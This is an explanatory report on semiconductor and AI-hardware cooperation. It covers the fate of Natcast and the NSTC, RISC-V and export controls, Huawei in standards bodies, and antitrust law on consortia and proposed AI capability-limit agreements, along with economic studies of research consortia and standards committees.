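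Chipmakers founded SEMATECH and paid about half its costs, so it could continue without federal money, whereas the Commerce Department organised Natcast and supplied virtually all its funding.

### What remains of the centre

Natcast laid off its staff and closed in September 2025. It offered its work to the Commerce Department and anyone else who could use it (Natcast, 2025). GAO reports that the department recovered most of the money it had paid Natcast, but $64.1 million had already gone to third parties for costs such as leases.

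The US Department of Commerce said that NIST would take over the National Semiconductor Technology Center and bring it into line with the law. NIST's *Charter of the National Semiconductor Technology Center* (2026) makes award winners, federal agencies and invited organisations its members. NIST may consult them about investments but does not have to, and the charter commits no money. As of May 2026, officials had not approached the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the National Science Foundation, although the law requires all three to be involved. GAO concluded that Commerce had lost at least two years of planning and still had no detailed plan to meet the law's requirements, and Commerce agreed to write one.

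By then the Department of Commerce had cancelled research awards worth $7.8 billion of the original $11 billion and spent about $507 million, mostly on NIST's own research. It now uses the fund largely to invest in individual companies. It awarded $150 million to xLight, which is developing a new light source for EUV lithography. NIST presented this as its first award since taking over the centre. Another $500 million went to SandboxAQ to find new chipmaking materials with AI, and $250 million to I-Pulse for chips that work in harsh environments. All three companies agreed to give the government shares. In October 2026 the department signed letters of intent with four companies for up to $389 million (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies*, 2026). On November 24 it announced a final award of up to $38 million to Diraq (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces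 Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026).

These investments may produce useful technology, and taxpayers will share in any profits. But an award to xLight does not give its competitors a laboratory or a right to its results. In December 2026 the NSTC exists in name but lacks the shared facilities that companies joined it to use. A former Commerce official told Zhang that, after years of wasted effort, many of those companies would probably not take part again.

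### Why RISC-V moved to Switzerland

A specification is less vulnerable than a laboratory because it needs little money and anyone can keep a copy. RISC-V, for example, is an open instruction set. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers, and programs compiled for one do not run directly on processors that use another. Intel and AMD control x86, the instruction set in most PCs and servers, and Arm charges companies to use its instruction set. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started RISC-V in 2010 so that anyone could build a processor without paying for the instruction set. Companies that use RISC-V can still keep their chip designs secret.

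RISC-V International, a non-profit association, maintains the specifications. Its members draft additions in technical groups and publish them for comment before the association approves them. Individuals can join for free, while companies at the highest membership level can have a seat on the board. Google, Qualcomm, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have all been members at that level.

RISC-V International began as an American foundation. In November 2019, six months after the United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist, the foundation announced that it would move to Switzerland. It completed the move in March 2020. Its chief executive, Calista Redmond, told Reuters that the US government had not restricted its work but that members were worried about political disruption.

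RISC-V's move from Delaware to Switzerland offers only limited protection. American export rules apply to American companies and technology abroad, so an American engineer has much the same obligations in a Swiss association as in a Delaware one. RISC-V is protected mainly because these rules generally exempt technology that its owner has made publicly available.

In October 2023 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, proposed that Americans should need an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. Senators Marco Rubio and Mark Warner also called for action. They feared that China would use the open project, with American help, to build processors that US sanctions could not reach. The Commerce Department told lawmakers in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks but had to avoid harming American companies that took part in the project.

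A licence requirement could stop Americans from contributing to RISC-V, but it couldn't take back specifications that Chinese engineers already have. Chinese companies would continue without the Americans and could develop a separate version. The United States has more control over who can manufacture advanced chips. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese designer of RISC-V processors, after a chip it had made for Sophgo appeared to match one in a Huawei AI accelerator. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but the United States blacklisted it in January 2025. Sophgo's engineers can still read every RISC-V specification, but they need a factory to make their chips.

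### RISC-V in AI chips

AI chips mostly use RISC-V for control, while specialised circuits do the heavy arithmetic. Nvidia puts between 10 and 40 small RISC-V processors in each of its chips for jobs such as managing power and security, and expected to ship about a billion of these processors in 2024. Meta's MTIA accelerators also contain RISC-V processors. The startup Tenstorrent goes further and builds its accelerators around hundreds of small RISC-V cores.

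RISC-V has made less progress in the main processors of AI servers, which usually come from Intel, AMD or companies that use Arm's instruction set. Alibaba introduced a RISC-V server processor, the C930, in 2025. That July, Nvidia said it would make CUDA work on servers with RISC-V main processors. In January 2026, SiFive, which sells RISC-V designs, joined NVLink Fusion so that its customers could connect their processors to Nvidia's GPUs.

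Like Caliptra, RISC-V does not make Nvidia's GPUs easier to replace.

### Huawei and the standards bodies

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, which meant companies needed a licence to give Huawei any technology covered by US export rules. This caused immediate trouble for standards groups, because their members discuss technical details before publishing them.

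The Wi-Fi Alliance and the SD Association, which sets standards for memory cards, restricted Huawei's participation within days, and Huawei suspended its work at JEDEC. Huawei was back in all three groups by the end of the month. The IEEE let Huawei's engineers keep working on standards but barred them from reviewing papers for its journals. It lifted that ban in early June, after the Commerce Department clarified the rules.

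The restrictions also led some American engineers to stay quiet in standards meetings that Huawei attended, because they did not know what they could legally say. This left Huawei freer to shape the standards. In June 2020 the Commerce Department therefore allowed companies to share some less sensitive technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended this exemption to other companies on the Entity List and to some software and encryption technology. An American engineer can now explain a proposed memory command to a committee that includes Huawei, but cannot use the exemption to help Huawei design a product.

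American and Chinese companies therefore still write some standards together, including CXL and the OSFP agreement. Alibaba joined UALink's board in January 2025.

### China's own links for AI clusters

Huawei has also developed its own link, UnifiedBus. Export controls keep it from using TSMC's most advanced factories, so its accelerators are individually weaker than Nvidia's, and it compensates by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 accelerators in one scale-up network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. In September 2025 Huawei announced a system with 8,192 accelerators for late 2026 and published the UnifiedBus 2.0 specification so that other companies could make compatible products.

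There is little evidence that other companies have adopted Huawei's UnifiedBus specification. Huawei reported selling more than 300 of its 384-accelerator systems to over 20 customers, but this shows demand for its machines rather than for the specification. When Huawei published version 2.0, no other large accelerator maker had announced a chip that used it. A competitor that adopted UnifiedBus would also depend on Huawei for future versions, much as a licensee of NVLink Fusion depends on Nvidia.

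Other large Chinese companies back different links. Alibaba's ALink builds on UALink's protocol, Tencent's ETH-X uses Ethernet, and the state-owned operator China Mobile sponsors a specification called OISA. Chinese chip and equipment makers have joined these projects, but the sponsors remain the most likely large customers. None of these links was common outside China by the end of 2025. Chinese buyers, like American ones, want an alternative to a dominant supplier's link, and they have had just as much trouble agreeing on one.

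### Would a world standard help a rival state?

A single world standard would spread design costs over more sales, the same advantage that Ethernet has over InfiniBand and native UALink. If China and the rest of the world use separate standards, manufacturers on each side have to recover those costs from a smaller market, and customers have fewer suppliers to choose from.

The case for restricting cooperation is strongest for scale-up networks, because a better network partly makes up for weaker chips. Engineers on a standards committee may also share more than the final specification contains, such as why they rejected an earlier design.

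Withholding a specification works only if the rival can't write its own. Huawei already has a working link of its own, so keeping it away from UALink would achieve little. Chinese companies find advanced factories and high-bandwidth memory much harder to replace than a specification, so export controls on these do more to slow China than restrictions on standards meetings would. Exclusion can also reduce competition at home, as it did when the US government kept Nikon and Canon out of the EUV consortium.

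A common standard could also make it easier to verify an agreement between governments on the use of AI chips. If American and Chinese chips reported their software and activity in the same format, inspectors could check both with the same tools. The two countries could agree on how a chip identifies itself and signs its records without sharing a network protocol, and could still compete on how they connect thousands of chips.

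## What competition law lets AI developers and chipmakers share

Export controls limit what American companies can share with certain foreign rivals. Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, covers agreements with any rival. It gives companies much more freedom to do research and write specifications together than to agree on prices, output or, probably, how capable their AI models may become.

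### Why agreements between rivals are suspect

Competitors have to offer lower prices or better products to win customers. If they agree not to compete, customers pay more or wait longer for improvements, and can't get a better deal elsewhere. The Sherman Act of 1890 therefore prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade.

American courts treat some agreements as illegal without asking whether they did harm in the particular case. According to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), these include direct restraints on prices, output and bidding, and agreements to divide a market. Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. They ask how much of the market the companies control, whether competition suffered, what customers gained, and whether a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same gain.

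Suppose two chipmakers test a new cooling material together instead of each paying $50 million for its own test. A court would weigh the savings against any loss of competition. If the two also agreed to charge at least $500 for every cooler, the court would rule the price agreement illegal without weighing its benefits against its harms.

Companies that lose an antitrust case may have to pay three times the damage they caused, plus the other side's legal costs. *Laws, Cases and Regulations*, a guide for consortia, says the risk of a violation has historically been small but the consequences are great.

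### The 1984 act and its extensions

Congress passed the National Cooperative Research Act in 1984 to remove some of the antitrust uncertainty around joint research. It later extended the act twice and renamed it the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993.

| Year | Work covered | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Joint research and development | Covers only what the joint project reasonably requires |
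| 1993 | Joint production | For the cap on damages, the main factories must be in the United States, and foreign owners must come from countries that treat American companies equally |
| 2004 | Standards bodies | Protects the body itself but not the companies that take part |

Under the act, courts must judge covered work by its effects. The companies may also recover their legal fees if they defeat an unreasonable lawsuit. According to the Justice Department, these two protections apply automatically, but companies must notify the government to limit the damages they might owe. They have 90 days from signing their agreement to send the Justice Department and the FTC the names of the parties and the project's nature and objectives. If they do so and the project later turns out to have cost customers $100 million, they would owe that amount plus interest and costs, instead of $300 million.

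Notification does not make an agreement legal, so the government can still sue and a court can still stop the project. The cap on damages applies only to conduct that the notification covers. The act does not protect exchanges of prices, costs or sales figures that the project doesn't need. It also does not protect most promises to limit members' other research, which matters for AI developers.

To qualify as a standards body under the 2004 extension, an organisation must have open and balanced procedures, offer a right of appeal and decide by consensus. A few companies writing a multi-source agreement would probably not qualify, though they could file notice of their joint development work as a research venture. According to notes to the U.S. Code, the extension did not change how courts review the conduct of a standards body's members.

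### The European rules

European Union law prohibits agreements that restrict competition unless they meet four conditions. They must improve production or promote technical progress, give customers a fair share of the benefit, impose no unnecessary restrictions, and leave enough competition in the market.

Since July 2023, a European regulation has automatically exempted many research agreements, without requiring notification. Competitors qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25% when they sign. Two companies with 20% and 10% of a market would therefore have to assess their own agreement against the four conditions. All partners must normally have full access to the results. If they also exploit the results jointly, the exemption continues for seven years after the first sale. They lose it entirely if they fix prices to customers or stop each other from doing independent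 research in unrelated fields.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a standard is normally lawful if anyone can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to use it, and outsiders can get access on reasonable and non-discriminatory (RAND) terms. A smaller group may be acceptable if open membership would have made the standard impossible.

A case about diesel cars shows the limits of lawful standardisation. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to avoid competing on cleaner exhausts. The companies had discussed the size of the tanks for AdBlue, a fluid that removes pollution, and how far a car should travel between refills. They could clean exhausts better than the law required, but each signalled to the others that it would not use the technology fully. The Commission did not object to their common design for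 the tank's filler neck, which standardised how parts connect but left the carmakers free to compete on how well their cars performed.

### How consortia reduce the risk

Consortia try to keep discussions technical. Lawyers often approve the agenda and may attend, and someone takes minutes. The IEEE tells participants in its standards meetings not to discuss product prices or the division of customers and markets. Open membership also makes a group less likely to be hiding a cartel, because any customer or competitor can attend.

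When companies need to compare figures, an outsider can collect them and publish only combined or anonymous results, as SEMATECH did. This works badly with few participants. If two chipmakers submit costs of $900 and $1,100 and receive an average of $1,000, each can work out the other's figure. In 2023, American agencies withdrew a rule of thumb they had offered health-care companies for surveys of prices and wages. It required data at least three months old from at least five providers, none of which supplied more than a quarter of any figure.

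### What replaced the American guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department also had general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The agencies said they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose members together held no more than 20% of the market. They said the same of research collaborations if at least three other independent research efforts remained.

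The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 without replacing them. Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance* reports that the agencies thought the guidelines did not reflect later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chairman, dissented.

On February 23, 2026, the agencies asked the public whether they should write new guidance and what it should cover, according to *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input on New Competitor Collaboration Guidance* (2026). The FTC mentioned joint licensing, data sharing and algorithmic pricing as possible subjects. In November, antitrust specialists were still calling for guidance on AI safety cooperation.

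Withdrawing the guidelines did not change the law, but companies lost a public statement of what the agencies would tolerate. They can still ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. Such a letter does not stop customers from suing, and the department can change its position. It approved the IEEE's patent policy in a 2015 letter, then criticised the policy and revised the letter in 2020.

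### An optical connector specification

If several chipmakers and cloud companies agree on the lasers and signals for an optical link, as the founders of Optical Compute Interconnect are doing, a court would almost certainly judge the agreement by its effects. Such an agreement gives buyers more suppliers, and the companies still compete on the price and quality of their parts.

The same meeting could also produce an illegal agreement, such as a minimum price for the connector or a promise not to buy any other design. Members might also hide relevant patents, a practice that the Rambus rulings made hard to challenge under American monopoly law. The safest specification covers only what the parts need in order to work together and leaves each company free to buy or sell something else.

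### When a standards group excludes a rival

Standards can also shut out a better product. In 1980 makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipe out of an influential American fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic pipe by 394 votes to 390. The steel companies argued that plastic was a fire hazard. A jury awarded a plastic-pipe maker $3.8 million, before the tripling that antitrust law requires, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the steel companies immunity.

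Nvidia's competitors and customers started several AI standards groups, and they could write specifications that suit their own designs and leave Nvidia less time to adapt. A competition-law complaint on these grounds is weak as long as Nvidia has a successful interconnect of its own and customers can still buy it. Rivals that pool their work to challenge a leader usually increase competition.

An agreement to buy only products that follow a shared specification is more likely to harm competition when its members make a larger share of purchases. If six cloud companies that buy 60% of all optical links promised one another to buy only links that follow their specification, a small supplier whose better design didn't follow it would lose access to most of the market at once. If each company decided for itself, the supplier could still win them over one by one. Large buyers can therefore publish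 a specification with little risk, but a joint promise to boycott everything else could bring a lawsuit.

### A joint purchase of accelerators

Five small AI developers might combine their chip orders to get a discount. If they bought jointly and remained free to buy elsewhere, a court would normally judge the arrangement by its effects on competition. If they bought separately but agreed on a maximum price, the court could condemn them as a buyers' cartel. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, as amended, would not help them much, because it covers research, production and standards rather than purchasing.

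Under the European guidelines, a buying group is unlikely to cause concern if its members together have no more than 15% of the market where they buy and no more than 15% of the market where they sell. Five developers that together buy 4% of accelerators and make 6% of AI sales would be well below both limits. Three large cloud companies with a combined half of all accelerator purchases would exceed the buying limit, and they could push prices low enough to discourage chipmakers from investing in new products.

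Joint purchasing also makes competitors' costs more alike. If accelerators account for 60% of the cost of running a model, developers that pay the same price for them can predict most of each other's costs. They would also learn from each other's orders how much computing power their rivals are about to have. An independent purchasing agent could collect the orders and keep each secret from the other members.

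### An agreement to limit how capable models become

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), AI companies would agree on the limits and would have to put safeguards in place before each step beyond them. One suggested measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text.

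Parts of this plan resemble ordinary standards work. Developers can agree on how to measure a model and still compete to build a better one. They can warn each other about a dangerous capability without discussing release dates. A developer can decide on its own to stop at a limit, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) finds that voluntary pauses raise little antitrust concern.

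A binding limit is much riskier because developers compete on capability. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration* considers a contract in which developers hire outside testers, notify each other if a model fails, and pause some of their research until it is safe to resume. A court might treat it as an agreement to restrict output. The 1984 act would offer little protection, because it generally excludes promises to limit members' own research outside the joint project.

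Safety is also a difficult defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The court held that a company can defend an agreement by showing that the agreement helps competition, but not by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

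AI developers would therefore do better to present their limits as a safety standard that helps customers choose products they can trust. Courts often judge such standards by their effects. The OpenAI proposal is closer to a safety standard than a fixed pause would be, since a developer could pass each limit with adequate safeguards. But if rivals have to approve the evidence for those safeguards, they have a commercial reason to refuse. An independent tester applying published criteria would remove much of that conflict of interest.

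### Does safety cooperation need a new law?

Consumers had sued over an alleged slowdown agreement before the OpenAI proposal. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and wrote that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. OpenAI then confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

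On September 18 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI for triple damages and a court order, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, and describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public." It also cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. The plaintiffs do not allege that the safety concerns are fake, and under the 1978 ruling they don't need to. They still have to prove an agreement, because discussing a slowdown or separately reaching similar decisions would not be enough.

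Most of the antitrust specialists quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a special exemption, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries had often used safety to justify standards that harmed competition. Another doubted that agencies had the authority or expertise to weigh safety against lost competition, and cited the 1978 ruling. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives AI companies more room for safety work than the debate suggests.

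An article in Lawfare argues for legislation because even the perception of antitrust risk can deter cautious companies from working together on safety. It suggests copying the exemption that already lets companies share information about cyberattacks. This would suit warnings about dangerous models, which only require companies to share information, but a law that protected capability limits would have to go much further because those limits restrict products.

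Critics suspect that the companies want protection from competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both an exemption and new regulations, which could keep newcomers out. Ferguson stressed that this was his personal opinion. The Trump administration later described the request as "moat-digging," Law360 reports.

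As a compromise, Congress has considered a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies. Senators had secured one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress could also set capability limits itself or have a regulator do so. Developers would then be obeying a law instead of making an agreement with their rivals, and the companies that profit from the limits would not decide where to set them.

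## What studies of many consortia and committees found

Economists have compared large numbers of research consortia and standards committees because a single case can't show whether companies would have done as well without cooperating. The studies below test some common explanations for why cooperation succeeds or fails, though none of them covers AI hardware.

### Japanese research consortia

Branstetter and Sakakibara (2002), in *When Do Research Consortia Work Well and Why?*, studied consortia that the Japanese government helped form between 1980 and 1992, after the VLSI project. They had usable data on about 145 consortia and nearly 500 companies, including some that had not joined.

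Officials at the Japanese Patent Office matched each consortium's goals to patent categories. Branstetter and Sakakibara then counted each company's patents in those categories before, during and after the project. They also counted the companies' American patents, because Japanese companies usually filed abroad only for their more promising inventions.

The main threat to such a study is selection bias. Companies that are already strong in a technology are more likely to join a consortium, and governments tend to start consortia in growing fields. Members might therefore patent more even if the consortium achieved nothing. To allow for this, Branstetter and Sakakibara controlled for earlier patents and compared members with similar non-members.

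The study's strictest comparison measured how much each company's patenting in a field changed once the consortium began. If non-members' patents rose from 100 to 120 a year and members' rose from 100 to 126, growth in the field would explain the rise to 120, and the estimated effect of membership would be 126/120 − 1, or 5%. The study found an effect of about that size for American patents. Most of the apparent benefit disappeared under this test, since a looser comparison had put members about 60% ahead in the first year.

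Even the 5% may be too high, since a company might join because it already plans to expand in that field. It may also be too low, because many patents from joint work before 1990 belonged to the consortium and are missing from the company figures. Consortium ownership also gave members a reason to hold back inventions until the project ended. Consistent with this, their lead over non-members shrank between the fourth and eighth years, when half of the consortia closed, and then grew again. But companies may also have needed that time to develop the joint results in their own laboratories.

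### Which consortia worked best

Companies often joined several consortia, so Branstetter and Sakakibara could compare how the same company did in different ones. This controlled for lasting differences between strong and weak companies. Their strictest analysis also controlled for differences between whole consortia, such as an unusually promising subject.

They used the similarity of members' patents to estimate how much the members could learn from each other. If one company has 30 patents in memory and 40 in lithography, and another has 40 and 30, their similarity is

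(30 × 40 + 40 × 30) / (50 × 50) = 0.96

where 50 is the square root of 30² + 40². Companies with no fields in common score 0. The average for a consortium was 0.47.

| Feature of the consortium | Measure | Link with members' patenting |
|---|---|---|
| Similar technology | Overlap between members' patents | Positive in every reported test |
| Rivalry in products | How often members sell in the same markets | Unclear: negative in four reported tests and positive in four, though the positive results could be due to chance |
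| Basic research | Managers' ratings | Positive |
| Central organisation | Managers' ratings | No clear link |
| Mix of industries | Managers' ratings | Negative, but not reliably |
| Budget | Estimated spending | Small in most tests |

In the strictest test, a 0.2 increase in technological similarity was associated with roughly a quarter more American patents. This fits d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, in which joint research works best when spillovers are large. The evidence for the basic research result is weaker because it comes from a smaller survey, and managers rated the projects at or near completion, which may have influenced their answers.

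The lack of a clear link with central organisation is surprising, given the attention that Japan's joint VLSI laboratory received. The weak link with budgets is harder to interpret. Branstetter and Sakakibara suggest that a consortium's design matters more than its money, but they had to assume that members shared each budget equally, and they could not see what companies spent on their own parallel research.

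*Japanese Research Consortia* (1998), an earlier study by the same economists, found that companies that joined consortia often spent more on research. Irwin and Klenow had estimated that companies in SEMATECH spent less. Joint research can therefore add to private research in some settings and replace it in others.

Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom work on closely related technology, as did companies in the most successful Japanese consortia. But the Japanese government often chose companies that did not compete directly, in markets where Japan had a small share. AI networking groups bring together direct competitors, including one that dominates the market. The Japanese consortia typically ran for four to eight years, while accelerator makers now release new products about once a year. Patents also don't show whether anyone adopted a specification, which matters most for UALink or Ultra Ethernet.

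### Do companies use joint research to collude?

Members of a research venture meet regularly, which could help them agree on prices. Sovinsky (2022), in *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?*, tested this with American ventures formed between 1986 and 2001. In 1993 the Justice Department made it easier for a company to escape prosecution by being the first to confess to a cartel. This made collusion riskier but left the technical benefits of joint research unchanged, so a fall in new ventures would suggest that some companies had joined ventures to collude.

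Sovinsky estimated that the change reduced the probability of joining a venture by 41% among computer and semiconductor makers. A 10% chance of joining, for example, would fall to about 6%. Some honest companies may have stayed away because any regular contact with rivals now looked more dangerous, so the estimate doesn't mean that 41% of ventures were cartels.

The sample covers the relevant industries but predates cloud companies that design their own chips. These companies also buy chips, and they now belong to many of the same groups as their suppliers. They have a strong reason to object to higher chip prices, though they could still collude with each other as buyers.

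Joint research may also be a safer choice than a merger. Using semiconductor data, Gugler and Siebert (2007) concluded in *Market Power versus Efficiency Effects of Mergers and Research Joint Ventures* that research ventures were a viable alternative to mergers because they can offer similar savings while the companies remain competitors.

### Why standards committees take so long

*Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010) examined the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's basic standards. Anyone may submit a draft, but the IETF approves it only after a working group reaches "rough consensus."

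Simcoe's model explains why companies may keep arguing when they would do better to settle. Suppose two companies each propose a design. If they agree today, the winner gains 100 and the loser 60, for a total of 160. Each expects to gain 75 from another round of argument, for a total of 150, so the loser needs 15 more to give in. A payment of 15 from the winner would settle it and leave the winner with 85. But standards groups discourage cash payments, so the winner has to offer a technical compromise. If the compromise lowers the winner's gain by 30 and raises the loser's by only 15, the winner is left with 70, which is less than the 75 it expects from another round, so it prefers to keep arguing.

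Delay is not always wasteful, because engineers may improve their designs in the meantime. Simcoe therefore needed to separate delay caused by commercial conflict from delay caused by ordinary technical work. He could compare standards with documents that the IETF publishes but does not endorse as standards. These go through the same review, but companies have less reason to fight over them.

The study followed 2,601 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003. Delay, measured from a draft's first submission to its last revision, averaged 774 days for standards and 595 days for documents that the IETF published without endorsement. Simcoe measured commercial interest with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on a working group's mailing list that had company addresses.

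Each extra percentage point of company participation added about 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with an unendorsed document. Company participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of nearly eight months. Other methods gave between 5.4 and 12.3 days per point, or five to twelve months in total. The comparison with unendorsed documents makes this some of the best evidence that commercial stakes slow a committee that works by consensus, but it doesn't show whether the slower standards were better.

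Conflict most delayed standards for applications and for moving data between programs, where technology was changing quickly, and had less effect on the more settled layers below. Similarly, as of 2026, Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have agreed on a common optical layer but still support different protocols above it.

The "suit-to-beard" ratio is less useful for comparing AI hardware groups, because nearly all their members are companies. UALink started from AMD's existing design and published its first specification within a year, less than half the IETF's average time. Companies that disliked the direction of an IETF standard had few alternatives. AI companies can start another group or publish their own protocol, so their disagreements may produce competing standards instead of long delays.

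A committee can also lose good ideas. The working-paper version of Ganglmair, Simcoe and Tarantino's *Learning When to Quit* (2018) estimated that 60% of IETF proposals were good enough to publish but only a third of those survived review. Proposers learned sooner whether an idea was worth pursuing when they had more experience or their proposal got more attention.

Farrell and Simcoe's *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* shows in theory that a neutral outsider can improve the outcome by breaking deadlocks. OpenAI may have played a similar part in developing MRC. It had no network card of its own to promote, though it was not neutral about what its network needed.

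### Choosing a friendly or a strict standards body

A company with a new technology can often choose which standards body to approach. *A Model of Forum Shopping* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice. A friendly body is more likely to endorse the technology, but its endorsement does less to convince customers.

In the model, customers adopt a technology if they expect a + b + c to be at least zero, where a is the technology's known appeal, b is a hidden quality that the standards body can check, and c is the value of concessions such as free patent licences. Suppose b is equally likely to take any value from −10 to 10. A friendly body endorses any proposal with b above −6, so it approves 80% of proposals, and their average b is 2. A strict body requires b above 4, so it approves only 30%, and their average b is 7.

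A technology with a known appeal of −1 can go to the friendly body, because −1 + 2 is above zero. One with an appeal of −5 would fail there unless its owner added concessions worth 3. The strict body's endorsement would win it customers without concessions, since −5 + 7 is above zero, but it would be much less likely to get that endorsement. Owners of stronger technology should therefore choose friendlier bodies and concede less.

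In *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (2006), Chiao, Lerner and Tirole tested this on nearly 60 bodies in computing, telecommunications and electronics. They scored each body from zero to four on how friendly it was to technology owners, with one point each for being a special-interest group, having only corporate members, approving standards by simple majority and having started after 1995.

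As the theory predicts, friendlier bodies asked for fewer concessions, with a correlation of −0.53. Bodies that required royalty-free licences had an average friendliness score of 0.6, compared with 1.6 for the others. Only about 9% of the bodies, or around five, had such a rule, and the sample left out bodies that had already failed. The study compares the rules of different bodies and does not follow companies as they choose between them, so it supports the theory only indirectly.

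Nvidia's behaviour is consistent with the theory. It has the strongest scale-up network, and it licenses NVLink on its own terms without seeking outside approval. But in the model, technology owners have to persuade separate customers. Meta helped write its own network protocol and buys the equipment that uses it, so it is both owner and customer and needs much less persuading.

### What happens when patent rules change

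The IEEE adopted a stricter patent policy in 2015. In a draft of *Standard-Setting and the Incentives to Innovate*, Bonani (2023) compared companies that had declared patents essential to IEEE standards with similar companies that had not, before and after the change. The draft estimated that standard-related patenting fell by 40.4% among the companies that had declared patents.

The published version, *Standard-setting and the incentives to innovate* (2026), also found a fall in patenting among owners of essential patents, but it found that other companies patented more, probably by enough to raise the total. This may help to explain the large figure in the draft, because a comparison group gives a misleading result if the new rule affects it too. If the owners went from 100 patents to 80 while other companies went from 100 to 130, the owners would end up 38% behind the others, although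 their own patenting had fallen by only 20%.

The 2026 result weakens the claim that limits on licensing reduce innovation overall, but it supports the narrower claim that these limits discourage companies that depend on royalties. Unlike Rambus, most large AI chipmakers earn their money from selling products.

Patent counts can also rise for reasons unrelated to better technology. *The Effect of Patent Pools on Patenting and Innovation* (Baron and Pohlmann, 2015) found that companies filed more patents related to a standard after a patent pool was announced. Some companies may have invented more, but others may have filed only to get a share of the pool's royalties.

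### Claims that rest on case histories

The strongest statistical findings are that companies with similar technology gain more from joint research and that commercial stakes slow consensus committees. The evidence is mixed on whether rivalry between members harms joint research.

Several claims that matter more for AI hardware rest on case histories alone. Intel's support for CXL and Microsoft's requirement for TPMs suggest that a dominant company can make a standard succeed. MRC suggests that a few large buyers can get competing suppliers to implement a protocol quickly. OpenCL's failure and Caliptra's design suggest that companies should share working code as well as a written specification. Each explanation is plausible, but other factors could also have contributed in every case. CXL, for example, also had familiar wiring and a simpler design for devices.

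Testing these claims would require many similar projects, some with a dominant backer or a large buyer and some without, and records of how each specification developed. Simcoe could measure delays at the IETF because its drafts and mailing lists are public, but UALink shows its drafts only to companies that pay for a higher level of membership.
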